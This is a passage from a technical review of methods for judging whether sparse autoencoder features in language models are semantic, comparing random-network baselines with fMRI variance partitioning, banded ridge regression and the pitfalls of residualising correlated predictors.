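Combining the two measures is more informative. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that covered more tokens generally had worse explanations. The trained model also had some features with high entropy and high scores, which Heap and colleagues regard as the complex semantic ones. Some probably are, but a feature can cover many tokens and still be shallow. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) lists a GPT-2 feature explained as "words starting with the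 letter 'L'". Like token concentration, entropy ignores context.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a different measure, whether a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data but different random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although features could still get high detection scores.

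That is a little puzzling if random networks mostly produce token features, since the token vectors are the same in every run. Perhaps 16,384 features are too few for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and each run groups the tokens differently.

In the trained model, unstable features were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. But some stable features responded to single words, so stability can be used to identify a random network but not to tell which features of a trained network are semantic.

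### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and left the language model intact. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the features' directions stay at random values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
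- Frozen encoder: the directions that detect features stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing takes the single feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing copies feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

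The following results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active features.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained SAEs. The probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did well on everything. Across layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each dictionary had only three runs, so the other 19 probing and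 editing comparisons are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

Still, the gaps are small given that the comparison dictionaries are partly random. Chanin estimates that noise alone can make two single runs of the probing test on the same SAE differ by up to 0.035, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72.

It also matters that the baselines are only partly random. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines have a trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder can also move considerably from its starting point. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction orthogonal to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Only the frozen-encoder baseline has random detectors,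 and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Even those detectors read the activations of a trained model, so they may pick up something the model learned.

Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure how many of the baselines' features track tokens. Their results on artificial data, where they knew the true features, are more relevant to tokens. They built activations from 3,200 features with very unequal frequencies, about 20 active at a time. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A top-k SAE recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which fits Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation of why common tokens take up so much of a dictionary. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the rarer features.

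### Are the features of a random network wrong?

One reply to these experiments is that a random network really does carry information about its input, so an SAE that finds token features in it may be describing it correctly. Heap and colleagues raise this themselves and give a simple model. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of strengths with few large entries, the columns of $D$ are directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

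$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The same strengths are still there, with new directions. An SAE could recover them even if $W$ is random.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network. The data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Before the network, an SAE could represent this data much more sparsely than structureless noise, as expected. After the network, the difference almost disappeared, because the noise had become easier to represent sparsely too. Random networks may therefore create some of the sparse structure that SAEs find, as well as preserving structure already in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in language models.

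The reply is right that a token feature can deserve a high score, since "the word 'small'" can be an accurate explanation of a feature in a random network. But the score is not evidence that the feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim more than this, and they accept that SAEs on trained models may capture much that random networks lack.

### From a dictionary's score to a single feature

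A null model shows what score to expect when nothing has been learned, but it doesn't show which features of a trained dictionary are real and which are spurious. If a random network and a trained one both have a feature for "small", the trained model may still use its own to predict the next word. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE never receives information about how later parts of the model use its features, so sensible downstream effects must come from the model. A feature with no counterpart in a random network isn't necessarily semantic either. It might detect that a word has already appeared in the text, which requires learned attention but doesn't depend on what the word means.

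Nulls that alter the dictionary have the same limitation. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a test that keeps every feature strength but reassigns it to a randomly chosen feature. This makes reconstruction worse, but as the paper notes, it could do so even if nobody could interpret the learned dictionary.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) checked individual features after they had passed such a screen. It used four SAEs trained on two small Pythia models and linked each feature to the next token most over-represented where the feature fired. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common there as usual. All 16 fake features failed, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features.

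The researchers then deleted the highest-scoring real features one at a time. They counted a feature as supported if deleting it harmed predictions of its linked token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could evaluate, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of other features with similar activity. The screen was therefore informative, but more than half the evaluated features that passed it were unsupported, some perhaps only because other features carry the same information. Each "concept" in this experiment was a single next token, so even a supported feature need not be semantic.

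## How do fMRI researchers divide explained variance between low-level and semantic features?

fMRI researchers predict brain activity from each group of stimulus properties alone and from all the groups together, then compare how much variance the predictions explain. From the differences, they work out how much variance only the semantic properties can explain, how much only the low-level ones can, and how much either could. They need this because sound and meaning are correlated in natural speech, much as token identity and topic are in a language model's activations. A brain area that responds only to sounds may therefore look as if it responds to meaning.

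### Encoding models

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity by measuring the changes in blood oxygen that follow it. The scanner records one value about every two seconds for each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across. A typical dataset has around 100,000 voxels.

An encoding model is a regression that predicts one voxel's values from properties of the stimulus. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, teach the procedure with film clips, and the steps for stories are much the same:

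1. Researchers describe the stimulus with one or more feature spaces. For a story, one space might hold the strength of each sound frequency and another the meaning of each word. Each space is a hypothesis about what a voxel responds to.
2. They reduce these descriptions to one row of numbers per scan. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so each row holds values from several earlier moments, often two to eight seconds back.
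3. They fit a separate regression for each voxel.
4. They use the fitted weights to predict the voxel's response to a story that they kept out of the fit.
5. They compare the accuracy with the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on data this noisy.

The regression is usually ridge regression. If $y$ is the voxel's response and $X$ is the table of stimulus properties, it finds the weights $b$ that minimise

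$$\|y - Xb\|^2 + \lambda\|b\|^2.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Without it, a regression on thousands of correlated properties would fit noise, and if there were more weights than scans, it would have no single best solution. Researchers fit the model to part of the training data with a range of penalties and keep the penalty whose model best predicts the rest.

fMRI researchers usually measure a model's accuracy by $R^2$, which has the same form as the fraction of variance explained for a dictionary. On new data, $R^2$ can fall below zero because a bad model can do worse than always predicting the mean.

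Even a perfect encoding model would not reach an $R^2$ of 1, because a voxel's response to the same story varies from one hearing to the next. Researchers therefore play the test story more than once to estimate how much of the variance repeats, which is the most a model can explain. If 60% of a voxel's variance repeats, an $R^2$ of 0.45 is three quarters of the maximum.

The regression is linear so that a feature space is credited only with information that is explicit in it. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, point out that a nonlinear regression could extract the content of an image from its pixels, and pixels would then predict voxels that respond to the content.

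### Variance partitioning with two feature spaces

Let $A$ be a low-level feature space and $B$ a semantic one. Researchers fit three models for each voxel, one with $A$, one with $B$ and one with both, and obtain $R^2_A$, $R^2_B$ and $R^2_{AB}$. Suppose that the variance explained by the joint model consists of a part $u_A$ that only $A$ can explain, a part $u_B$ that only $B$ can explain, and a part $s$ that either can. Then

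$$R^2_A = u_A + s, \qquad R^2_B = u_B + s, \qquad R^2_{AB} = u_A + u_B + s.$$

These are three equations with three unknowns, and solving them gives

$$u_A = R^2_{AB} - R^2_B, \qquad u_B = R^2_{AB} - R^2_A, \qquad s = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{AB}.$$

The unique variance of a feature space is how much the joint model's score falls when researchers remove that space. The shared variance is the sum of the two spaces' separate scores minus the joint score.

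Suppose the low-level space explains 0.30 of a voxel's variance, the semantic space 0.40, and the two together 0.45. The low-level space's unique part is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and the semantic space's is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. The shared part is 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.25, more than half of what the joint model explains.

Reporting only the semantic model's score would attribute 0.40 to meaning, while reporting only its unique part would attribute 0.15. Both figures are correct, but the first includes the shared 0.25 and the second excludes it. The unique parts suggest that the voxel carries some information of each kind, but the shared 0.25 could come from a response to sound, to meaning or to a mixture, and we can't tell which from these three scores. The formula for $s$ can also give a negative number, which is impossible for a real overlap.

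### Why the number of parts grows so fast

With more feature spaces, each part of the explained variance corresponds to one combination of spaces that could explain it. Each of the $m$ spaces is either in the combination or not, so there are $2^m$ combinations. Excluding the empty one, which explains no variance, leaves $2^m - 1$ parts.

Three spaces give seven parts: three unique ones, three that exactly two spaces share, and one that all three share. The formulas extend in the same way:

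$$u_A = R^2_{ABC} - R^2_{BC}$$

$$s_{AB} = R^2_{AC} + R^2_{BC} - R^2_C - R^2_{ABC}$$

$$s_{ABC} = R^2_A + R^2_B + R^2_C - R^2_{AB} - R^2_{AC} - R^2_{BC} + R^2_{ABC}$$

Here $s_{AB}$ is the variance that $A$ and $B$ both explain but $C$ does not. Calculating all seven parts requires a separate model for every combination of feature spaces. The part that all three spaces share is calculated from seven estimated scores, so an error in any of them affects it.

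Dividing explained variance among five feature spaces gives 31 parts, and dividing it among 22 gives more than four million. Researchers want to use that many feature spaces. *Encoding models in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Deniz, 2025) describes a framework that can fit dozens of models at once, each with up to several thousand features.

### Sound, articulation and meaning in natural speech

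de Heer, Huth and colleagues (2017), in *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing*, used the three-way version on recordings of seven people listening to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. Ten stories, about two hours in all, served for training. The test story lasted ten minutes, and each person heard it twice. The feature spaces were:

- Spectral: 80 numbers for the strength of different sound frequencies, taken from a model of the inner ear.
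- Articulatory: 22 yes-or-no properties of speech sounds, such as whether the speaker makes them with both lips.
- Semantic: 985 numbers per word, which reflect how often the word occurs within 15 words of each of 985 common words in a large collection of text. Words with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "cat", get similar numbers.

With four time delays, the semantic space needs 3,940 weights per voxel, more than the 3,737 time points available for training, so the regression depends heavily on the regularization penalty.

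Each space on its own gave the following correlations between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise and averaged over the two hemispheres. The averages include only voxels that responded reliably to stories.

| Region | Spectral | Articulatory | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Speech premotor area | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Broca's area | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
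| Rest of cortex | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.28 corresponds to about 8% of the explainable variance, so the partition covers a fairly small share of these voxels' responses. In auditory cortex, the three spaces do almost equally well, and these scores alone can't show whether it responds to sound, meaning or both.

In the variance partition, the spectral and semantic spaces explained mostly different variance in auditory cortex. Most of the variance that the articulatory space explained there could also be explained by one or both of the other spaces. Outside auditory cortex, the semantic space explained the most variance, including most of what the other two explained.

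Within auditory cortex, the unique part for spectral features was largest nearest the middle of the brain, the part for articulatory features along the upper ridge of the temporal lobe, and the part for semantic features further down its side. The centres of these parts followed this order in both hemispheres of all seven listeners. The regressions used no information about where a voxel was, so the consistent order is good evidence that the unique parts reflect real differences between voxels.

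The shared parts are harder to interpret. In some regions near auditory cortex and in the frontal lobe, the variance shared by articulation and meaning was the largest part. De Heer and colleagues suggest that the articulatory space may overlap so much with the others because articulation is correlated with sound and meaning in natural speech, or because fMRI is too slow to isolate the brain's response to individual speech sounds.

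Variance is unique to a feature space only relative to the other spaces in the model. The semantic space's unique variance in auditory cortex might come from something correlated with meaning that none of the three spaces includes, such as attention. If attention alone were responsible, all the voxels in the region should prefer the same kinds of words. De Heer and colleagues found that the voxels' preferences varied no less than in randomly placed regions of the same size. This makes a single hidden cause unlikely, but they accept that another set of features, such as intonation, could be responsible.

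Because of noise, a joint model sometimes scored lower on the test story than one of its feature spaces did alone, usually when the researchers combined the large semantic space with a small one that added little. The formulas then give negative values for some parts of the variance. De Heer and colleagues corrected this by making the smallest changes to the seven scores, measured by their sum of squares, that left no part below zero. In simulations, the correction reduced error and bias. It also removes every negative part from the results, whatever its cause.

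"Semantic" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a dictionary feature. Each word has the same 985 numbers wherever it occurs, so the semantic space can't separate the two senses of "bank". A word's identity also largely determines its articulation. The articulatory and semantic spaces therefore mostly take variance that word identity could predict and divide it between the word's form and its meaning. In a language model, nearly all of this variance would belong to the token part.

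### Separating words from context in the cerebellum

LeBel, Jain and Huth (2021), in *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, added a feature space that does depend on context. They wanted to know whether the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for its role in movement, processes the sounds of speech or its meaning. Five people listened to 5.4 hours of stories, and the researchers used five feature spaces:

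- 256 sound frequencies
- 22 articulatory properties
- 17 parts of speech
- the same kind of 985 numbers per word that de Heer and colleagues used
- 768 numbers per word from a middle layer of an early GPT language model, which received up to 25 words of context

The last space consists of activations like those on which researchers train dictionaries. It predicted responses best, in both the cerebellum and the cortex.

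LeBel and colleagues considered 31 parts too many to interpret, so they fitted only six models, one with all five feature spaces and five that each left out one space. Subtracting the variance explained by each smaller model from that explained by the full model gave the part unique to the omitted space. They grouped the remaining explained variance into a single "nonunique" part, which was the largest in both the cerebellum and the cortex. In the cerebellum, only the contextual space's unique part was significantly above zero.

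The other spaces have small unique parts partly because of the design. Adding a space that overlaps with one already in the model shrinks the unique parts of both, and an exact copy would reduce both to zero. The contextual space overlaps with the word-level one because the language model's activations also carry information about the current word. The word-level space could therefore have a small unique part even if the cerebellum represents the meanings of individual words.

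LeBel and colleagues broke down the nonunique variance by comparing the contextual space with each of the others in turn, using the two-space formulas. In the cerebellum, sound and articulation explained almost no variance beyond what the contextual space explained. In the cortex they did explain more, as in the earlier study. But the variance they shared with the contextual space in the cerebellum was above zero, and LeBel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a response to sound or articulation there.

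Some of the overlap may be trivial, because all five feature spaces distinguish speech from silence. A voxel that responded only to whether someone was talking would contribute to the shared variance, even though it represented neither phonetics nor meaning.

The results also depend somewhat on the corrections. Before correction for noise, all five unique parts were smaller in the cerebellum than in the cortex. After it, the unique parts of the two semantic spaces were larger in the cerebellum. When LeBel and colleagues leave out the correction for negative parts, they first list the sound frequencies as having significant unique variance in the cerebellum and then say they don't. The main finding, that the contextual space explains variance the others can't, holds either way. It's the closest parallel in these studies to finding variance in the context part, though 25 words of context include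 shallow information such as the previous word.

### Splitting the variance with the product measure

The product measure avoids the growing number of parts by giving each feature space a single share. It requires only one joint model, whose prediction is the sum of a contribution $\hat{y}_j$ from each space. Dupré la Tour and colleagues adapted it to penalised regressions and held-out data. If the response has a mean of zero, its $R^2$ can be rewritten as

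$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_t \hat{y}_t\,(2y_t - \hat{y}_t)}{\sum_t y_t^2}.$$

Replacing the first $\hat{y}_t$ with the contribution of one space gives that space's share:

$$\tilde{R}^2_j = \frac{\sum_t \hat{y}_{j,t}\,(2y_t - \hat{y}_t)}{\sum_t y_t^2}.$$

The contributions sum to the whole prediction, so the shares always sum to $R^2$. The measure divides shared variance among the spaces according to the weights in the joint model instead of reporting it separately.

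The earlier example shows how much the division of shared variance depends on those weights. Suppose that each space has just one property, that both properties correlate positively with the voxel, and that the researcher fits an ordinary regression without a penalty and scores it on the same data. A correlation of 0.58 between the two properties would then produce the scores of 0.30 for the low-level space, 0.40 for the semantic space and 0.45 for both together. The product measure gives the low-level space 0.15 and the semantic space 0.30, which means it assigns 0.10 of the shared 0.25 to the low-level space and 0.15 to the semantic space.

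But a correlation of 0.96 between the properties would produce the same three scores, and the shares would then be −0.45 and 0.90. The regression gives the low-level property a negative weight, which cancels a part of the semantic property that is unrelated to the voxel's response. Variance partitioning gives identical results in the two cases. The low-level space still helps despite its negative share, since dropping it would lower the score by 0.05.

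Dupré la Tour and colleagues say that small negative shares can be ignored. They acknowledge that large ones are hard to interpret, and suggest that removing or merging feature spaces can sometimes help.

### Banded ridge regression

The shares depend on the weights, and the weights depend on the penalty. Ordinary ridge regression applies one penalty to the whole model, which suits feature spaces of different sizes badly. A penalty strong enough to stop 985 semantic properties from fitting noise may suppress 22 useful articulatory ones. Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant (2019), in *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors*, therefore proposed banded ridge regression for encoding models. It gives each feature space its own penalty and minimises

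$$\Big\|y - \sum_i X_i b_i\Big\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \|b_i\|^2.$$

This is equivalent to dividing each feature space by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ and then using ordinary ridge regression. A large penalty shrinks a space's features so much that they barely affect the model's predictions. Researchers choose the penalties separately for each voxel by testing combinations on held-back training data. If a space adds more noise than useful information, the best combination gives it a very large penalty.

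The penalties determine how the model divides shared variance between feature spaces. Suppose two spaces consist of the same single property, with weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ and penalties $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Only the sum of the weights affects the prediction, and the fitted weights satisfy $\lambda_1 b_1 = \lambda_2 b_2$. With equal penalties, each space gets half the total weight. If $\lambda_2$ is 100 times $\lambda_1$, the first space gets 99% of it. Different pairs of penalties can give exactly the same predictions, so prediction accuracy can't show which division is right.

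Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Ordinary ridge regression divided the shared variance equally among redundant feature spaces, while banded ridge regression assigned it to the better space when one was strictly better. When two spaces were identical, its result depended on details such as where the search started.

They also compared the methods on real data, using 22 feature spaces to predict how one person's brain responded to short films. To count how many spaces a model effectively used, they took the exponential of the entropy of the product-measure shares, which equals $k$ when $k$ spaces have equal shares. Among the best-predicted voxels, this number was mostly between 2.4 and 10.3 with ordinary ridge regression and between 1.0 and 3.7 with banded ridge regression. The banded version also predicted new data better, but this doesn't show that the voxels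 carry no information about the spaces it ignored.

Giving shared variance to the feature space that predicts better seems to work well for the film clips in the tutorial by Dupré la Tour and colleagues. One space describes motion in each part of the screen, and the other labels the objects and actions in the scene. On its own, the semantic space predicts responses even in early visual areas, which process simple patterns, because certain objects tend to move in certain ways. When banded ridge regression fits both spaces together, the semantic space predicts responses only in areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies, and the motion space predicts them only in early visual and motion-sensitive areas.

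This agrees with what neuroscientists already know about the visual system, which is a useful check. But we have no comparable map of which dictionary features should be semantic. If a feature's semantic and token explanations overlapped heavily, banded ridge regression might give nearly all the shared variance to whichever explanation predicted slightly better.

The example voxel is a less extreme case, since its low-level space uniquely explains 0.05 of the variance. With plenty of data, banded ridge regression should keep both spaces. With little data, the 0.05 might not outweigh the added noise, and the semantic space could be credited with the full 0.40.

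### Counting shared variance as explained

Researchers can also report the shared variance as a fraction of what one model explains. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026) did this to investigate why the activations of speech-recognition and other speech models predict brain activity so well. They used recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to half an hour of a podcast. They compared the models' activations with six groups of interpretable features, ranging from sound frequencies to yes-or-no questions about each word's meaning, and fitted the joint models with banded ridge regression.

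For each layer of a speech model, the researchers divided the variance that the layer shared with the interpretable features by the total variance that the layer explained. In the example voxel, the same calculation for the semantic space gives 0.25/0.40, or 63%. The interpretable features could account for nearly all the variance explained by early speech-model layers and a substantial majority even in late ones. The share they could not account for grew with depth.

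Shimizu and colleagues conclude that the speech models predict brain activity mostly because they have learned these simpler features. The ratio credits the interpretable features with all the variance they share with a model, whereas de Heer and colleagues report shared variance separately. Some of the interpretable features also come from questions about a word's meaning together with up to three seconds of preceding speech, so a model could have a high ratio because it represents meaning in context.

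## What goes wrong when shared variance is assigned or removed?

Variance that two feature spaces can both explain is not evidence for either of them. If researchers credit it to one space, as Shimizu and colleagues credit it to the interpretable features in their ratio, or remove it before fitting a model, they decide in advance part of what they wanted to find out. The calculation can also be misleading, since it sometimes gives a negative overlap, or unique variance for a space that adds nothing.

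### Three explanations for the same brain areas

Three areas of the human brain respond more to pictures of places than to pictures of objects: the parahippocampal place area, the retrosplenial complex and the occipital place area. Some neuroscientists think these areas respond to simple visual patterns, others to distance, and others to the kinds of object in view. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, compared the three ideas. They used brain responses from four people who looked at 1,386 photographs, and kept 126 of the photographs for testing. The feature spaces were:

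- Fourier power: nine numbers for the amount of coarse and fine detail at four orientations, and overall.
- Distance: five categories for how far away the main content looked to human raters, from under 2 feet to over 100 feet.
- Object category: 19 yes-or-no labels, such as "sky" and "furniture".

All three spaces predicted responses well in all three areas. Object category did best in two of the areas and about as well as distance in the retrosplenial complex. But either of the other two spaces could also explain most of the variance that any one space explained, and only object category explained some variance that the others did not.

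Lescroart and colleagues leave open whether object category is the right explanation. The areas might respond to all three properties, or to just one that is correlated with the others in photographs. For example, distant scenes tend to contain sky and a thin horizon. The label "sky" correlated at 0.39 with one of the far distance categories and at 0.27 with fine horizontal detail. The object category model is more accurate, but the other two models are smaller and would be preferred for simplicity.

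Fourier power explained no unique variance, but that isn't good evidence that it has no effect. Lescroart and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Nasr and Tootell in which the parahippocampal place area responded more to horizontal and vertical detail than to oblique detail, even when the images contained only simple shapes. The partition may have counted a real effect as shared, or the effect may not carry over to natural photographs.

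The overlap was large even though the average correlation between features in different spaces was only 0.11. To find out why, Lescroart and colleagues simulated 761 voxels twice, using the same photographs. When they gave the voxels partly random weights, each space explained some unique variance. When they used the weights estimated from the real voxels, most of the variance was shared, because the real voxels had large weights on the correlated features. The amount of shared variance therefore depends on the voxel as well as the stimuli. By the same logic, we couldn't use a correlation between token identity and topic across a corpus to determine how much the two explanations overlap for a particular dictionary feature.

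Lescroart and colleagues recommend collecting natural photographs in which the three properties are less correlated. They advise against filtering the unwanted property out of the images, because the visual system is nonlinear and may restore it. People can similarly hear a pitch whose frequency is missing from the sound.

### Negative shared variance

The formula for shared variance treats two predictors as partly redundant, but predictors can also help each other. Suppose one microphone records speech plus a background hum, and a second records only the hum. Let the speech $s$ and the hum $n$ be independent, each with a variance of 1, and suppose that a voxel responds only to the speech:

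$$y = s, \qquad x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The first recording alone explains half the variance of $y$, because half of the recording's variance is hum. The second alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, since $y = x_1 - x_2$. The shared part is therefore 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

Statisticians call this suppression. The unique part of $x_2$ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though the voxel doesn't respond to the hum. The recording of the hum helps only because the regression can use it to cancel the hum in the other recording. A predictor with unique variance therefore improves the prediction, but the voxel may not respond to it.

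Redundancy and suppression can also cancel out. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, simulated two predictors whose correlations with the outcome were 0.32 and 0.22, and varied the correlation $r_{12}$ between the predictors. With two predictors, the joint score is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2},$$

which gives these values:

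| Correlation between predictors | Joint $R^2$ | Shared part |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.295 | −0.144 |
| 0 | 0.151 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| 0.75 | 0.103 | 0.047 |
| 0.934 | 0.151 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.175 | −0.024 |

At a correlation of 0.934, the predictors are nearly interchangeable, yet the shared part is zero. A shared part near zero is therefore weak evidence that two feature spaces are unrelated. However, Vanhove (2021) points out in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing* that holding the correlations with the outcome fixed forces the true weights to change, so the rows describe different processes rather than one process with increasingly correlated predictors.

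Wurm and Fisicaro cite a textbook's view that suppression is rare in real data. That may be true of regressions with a few carefully chosen predictors, but in feature spaces with hundreds of columns there are many more ways for one column to cancel part of another.

### Controlling for an imperfect measure

Unique variance, which the other space can't explain, is safer to interpret than shared variance only if the other space fully describes the hypothesis it represents. Nine numbers are a crude summary of the visual patterns in a photograph, so the variance unique to object category might come from patterns that those numbers miss.

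Suppose a voxel responds only to a nuisance $n$, so that $y = n$. The researcher measures $n$ with a reliability of 0.8, so 80% of the measurement's variance reflects $n$ and the rest is random error. A semantic property $s$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $n$ and no effect of its own on the voxel. The measurement alone explains 0.80 of the voxel's variance, $s$ alone explains 0.64, and the two together explain 0.852. The share explained only by $s$ is therefore about 0.05, although it would be zero if the researcher had measured $n$ perfectly.

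In general, if the reliability is $\rho$ and the correlation between $s$ and $n$ is $r$, the false unique part is

$$\frac{r^2(1-\rho)^2}{1-\rho r^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a reliability of 0.4 would raise it to 0.31. Bringing it below 0.01 would require a reliability of about 0.92.

Controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave a false association, and more data won't fix this. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use the example of swimming pool deaths and ice cream sales, which both rise with temperature. In their simulation of 120 days, the correlation between deaths and sales was 0.49. It fell to −0.02 when they controlled for recorded temperature, but only to 0.33 when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4. Controlling for the ratings left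 a statistically significant false association in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

Larger samples make such errors more likely because they make it easier to detect the small association that the imperfect control leaves behind. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate is 25% rather than the intended 5%. At a reliability of 0.4, it is 76%. They recommend structural equation models, which can include measurement error explicitly.

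Winship and Western (2016) argue that when predictors are highly correlated, a small error in a model's assumptions can greatly change its estimates.

Token identity has an advantage here over broader sets of shallow statistics, because the researcher knows it exactly. There are too many short token sequences to include them all, so any practical set of predictors will miss some of what those sequences explain. Since researchers can test dictionary features on millions of tokens, even a tiny leftover effect would be statistically significant.

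### What residualising does

Researchers often residualise a predictor instead of subtracting scores. They regress it on the other predictors with a linear model and keep only the part the model fails to predict. García García, Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Enlarging of the sample to address multicollinearity*, note that researchers in many fields use this procedure to fit models with correlated predictors.

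The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows what the procedure achieves. Let $X_A$ hold the low-level properties and $X_B$ the semantic ones, and fit both without a penalty:

$$y = X_A b_A + X_B b_B + e.$$

Define the matrix

$$M_A = I - X_A(X_A^\top X_A)^{-1}X_A^\top.$$

Multiplying any variable by $M_A$ subtracts its linear prediction from the low-level properties. According to the theorem, the semantic weights in the joint regression are

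$$b_B = (X_B^\top M_A X_B)^{-1} X_B^\top M_A\, y.$$

Regressing the residualised response $M_A y$ on the residualised semantic properties $M_A X_B$ gives these properties exactly the same weights as the joint regression. Regressing the original response $y$ on $M_A X_B$ does too, because applying $M_A$ twice has the same effect as applying it once. Residualising the semantic properties therefore doesn't change their weights, because the joint regression already adjusts for the low-level properties.

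Wurm and Fisicaro demonstrate this with the times ten people took to read seven sentences. The predictors were the number of words and the number of new arguments, roughly things a sentence mentions for the first time. The two had a correlation of 0.70. The table gives each weight in seconds, with its standard error in brackets.

| Model | Words | New arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Each predictor alone | 0.437 (0.090) | 1.512 (0.477) |
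| Both predictors | 0.317 (0.110) | 0.664 (0.424) |
| Both, words residualised | 0.317 (0.110) | 1.512 (0.305) |
| Both, new arguments residualised | 0.437 (0.079) | 0.664 (0.424) |

Residualising the number of words doesn't change its own weight or standard error, but it more than doubles the weight for new arguments, which becomes the same as when new arguments was the only predictor in the model. This larger weight doesn't account for sentence length, because residualising assigns new arguments all the variance that either predictor could explain. The smaller standard error for new arguments also makes the result look more certain than it is.

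### Objections to residualising

Vanhove simulated this distortion with two predictors whose true weights were 0.4 and 1.9 and whose correlation was 0.98. Residualising one predictor made its estimated weight neither more accurate nor more stable. The other predictor's estimate became more stable, but it no longer estimated that predictor's original weight. If the predictors have equal variance and the researcher residualises the stronger one, the expected weight of the weaker one rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.98 × 1.9, or about 2.3.

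Vanhove also quotes York's 2012 paper, *Residualization is not the answer*, which identifies the basic problem as a lack of information. If two predictors nearly always vary together, the data contain few cases that could separate their effects, and no statistical procedure can add more. York suggests finding or creating conditions in which the predictors vary more independently, collecting more data, and adding other variables that explain some of the remaining variance in the outcome. Lescroart and colleagues' proposal for new photographs is an example of the first suggestion.

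*In Epigenomic Studies, Including Cell-Type Adjustments in Regression Models Can Introduce Multicollinearity* describes an association in real data between a chemical change to DNA and body mass index that seemed to reverse direction when researchers adjusted for the mix of cell types. They tried residualising, which meant regressing the cell types out of the DNA measurements first, but this didn't resolve the problem whether they removed the cell types one at a time or all at once. Removing them all at once couldn't help because, by the theorem, it gives the same weight as the joint model.

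Wurm and Fisicaro also object to how researchers describe residualised variables. One study of word recognition called a variable "residual meaningfulness" and then, in the same sentence, just "meaningfulness". A residualised variable is the error made in predicting the original property from something else, not a purer measure of that property. The same objection would apply to calling a feature "semantic" just because it was learned after token information was removed.

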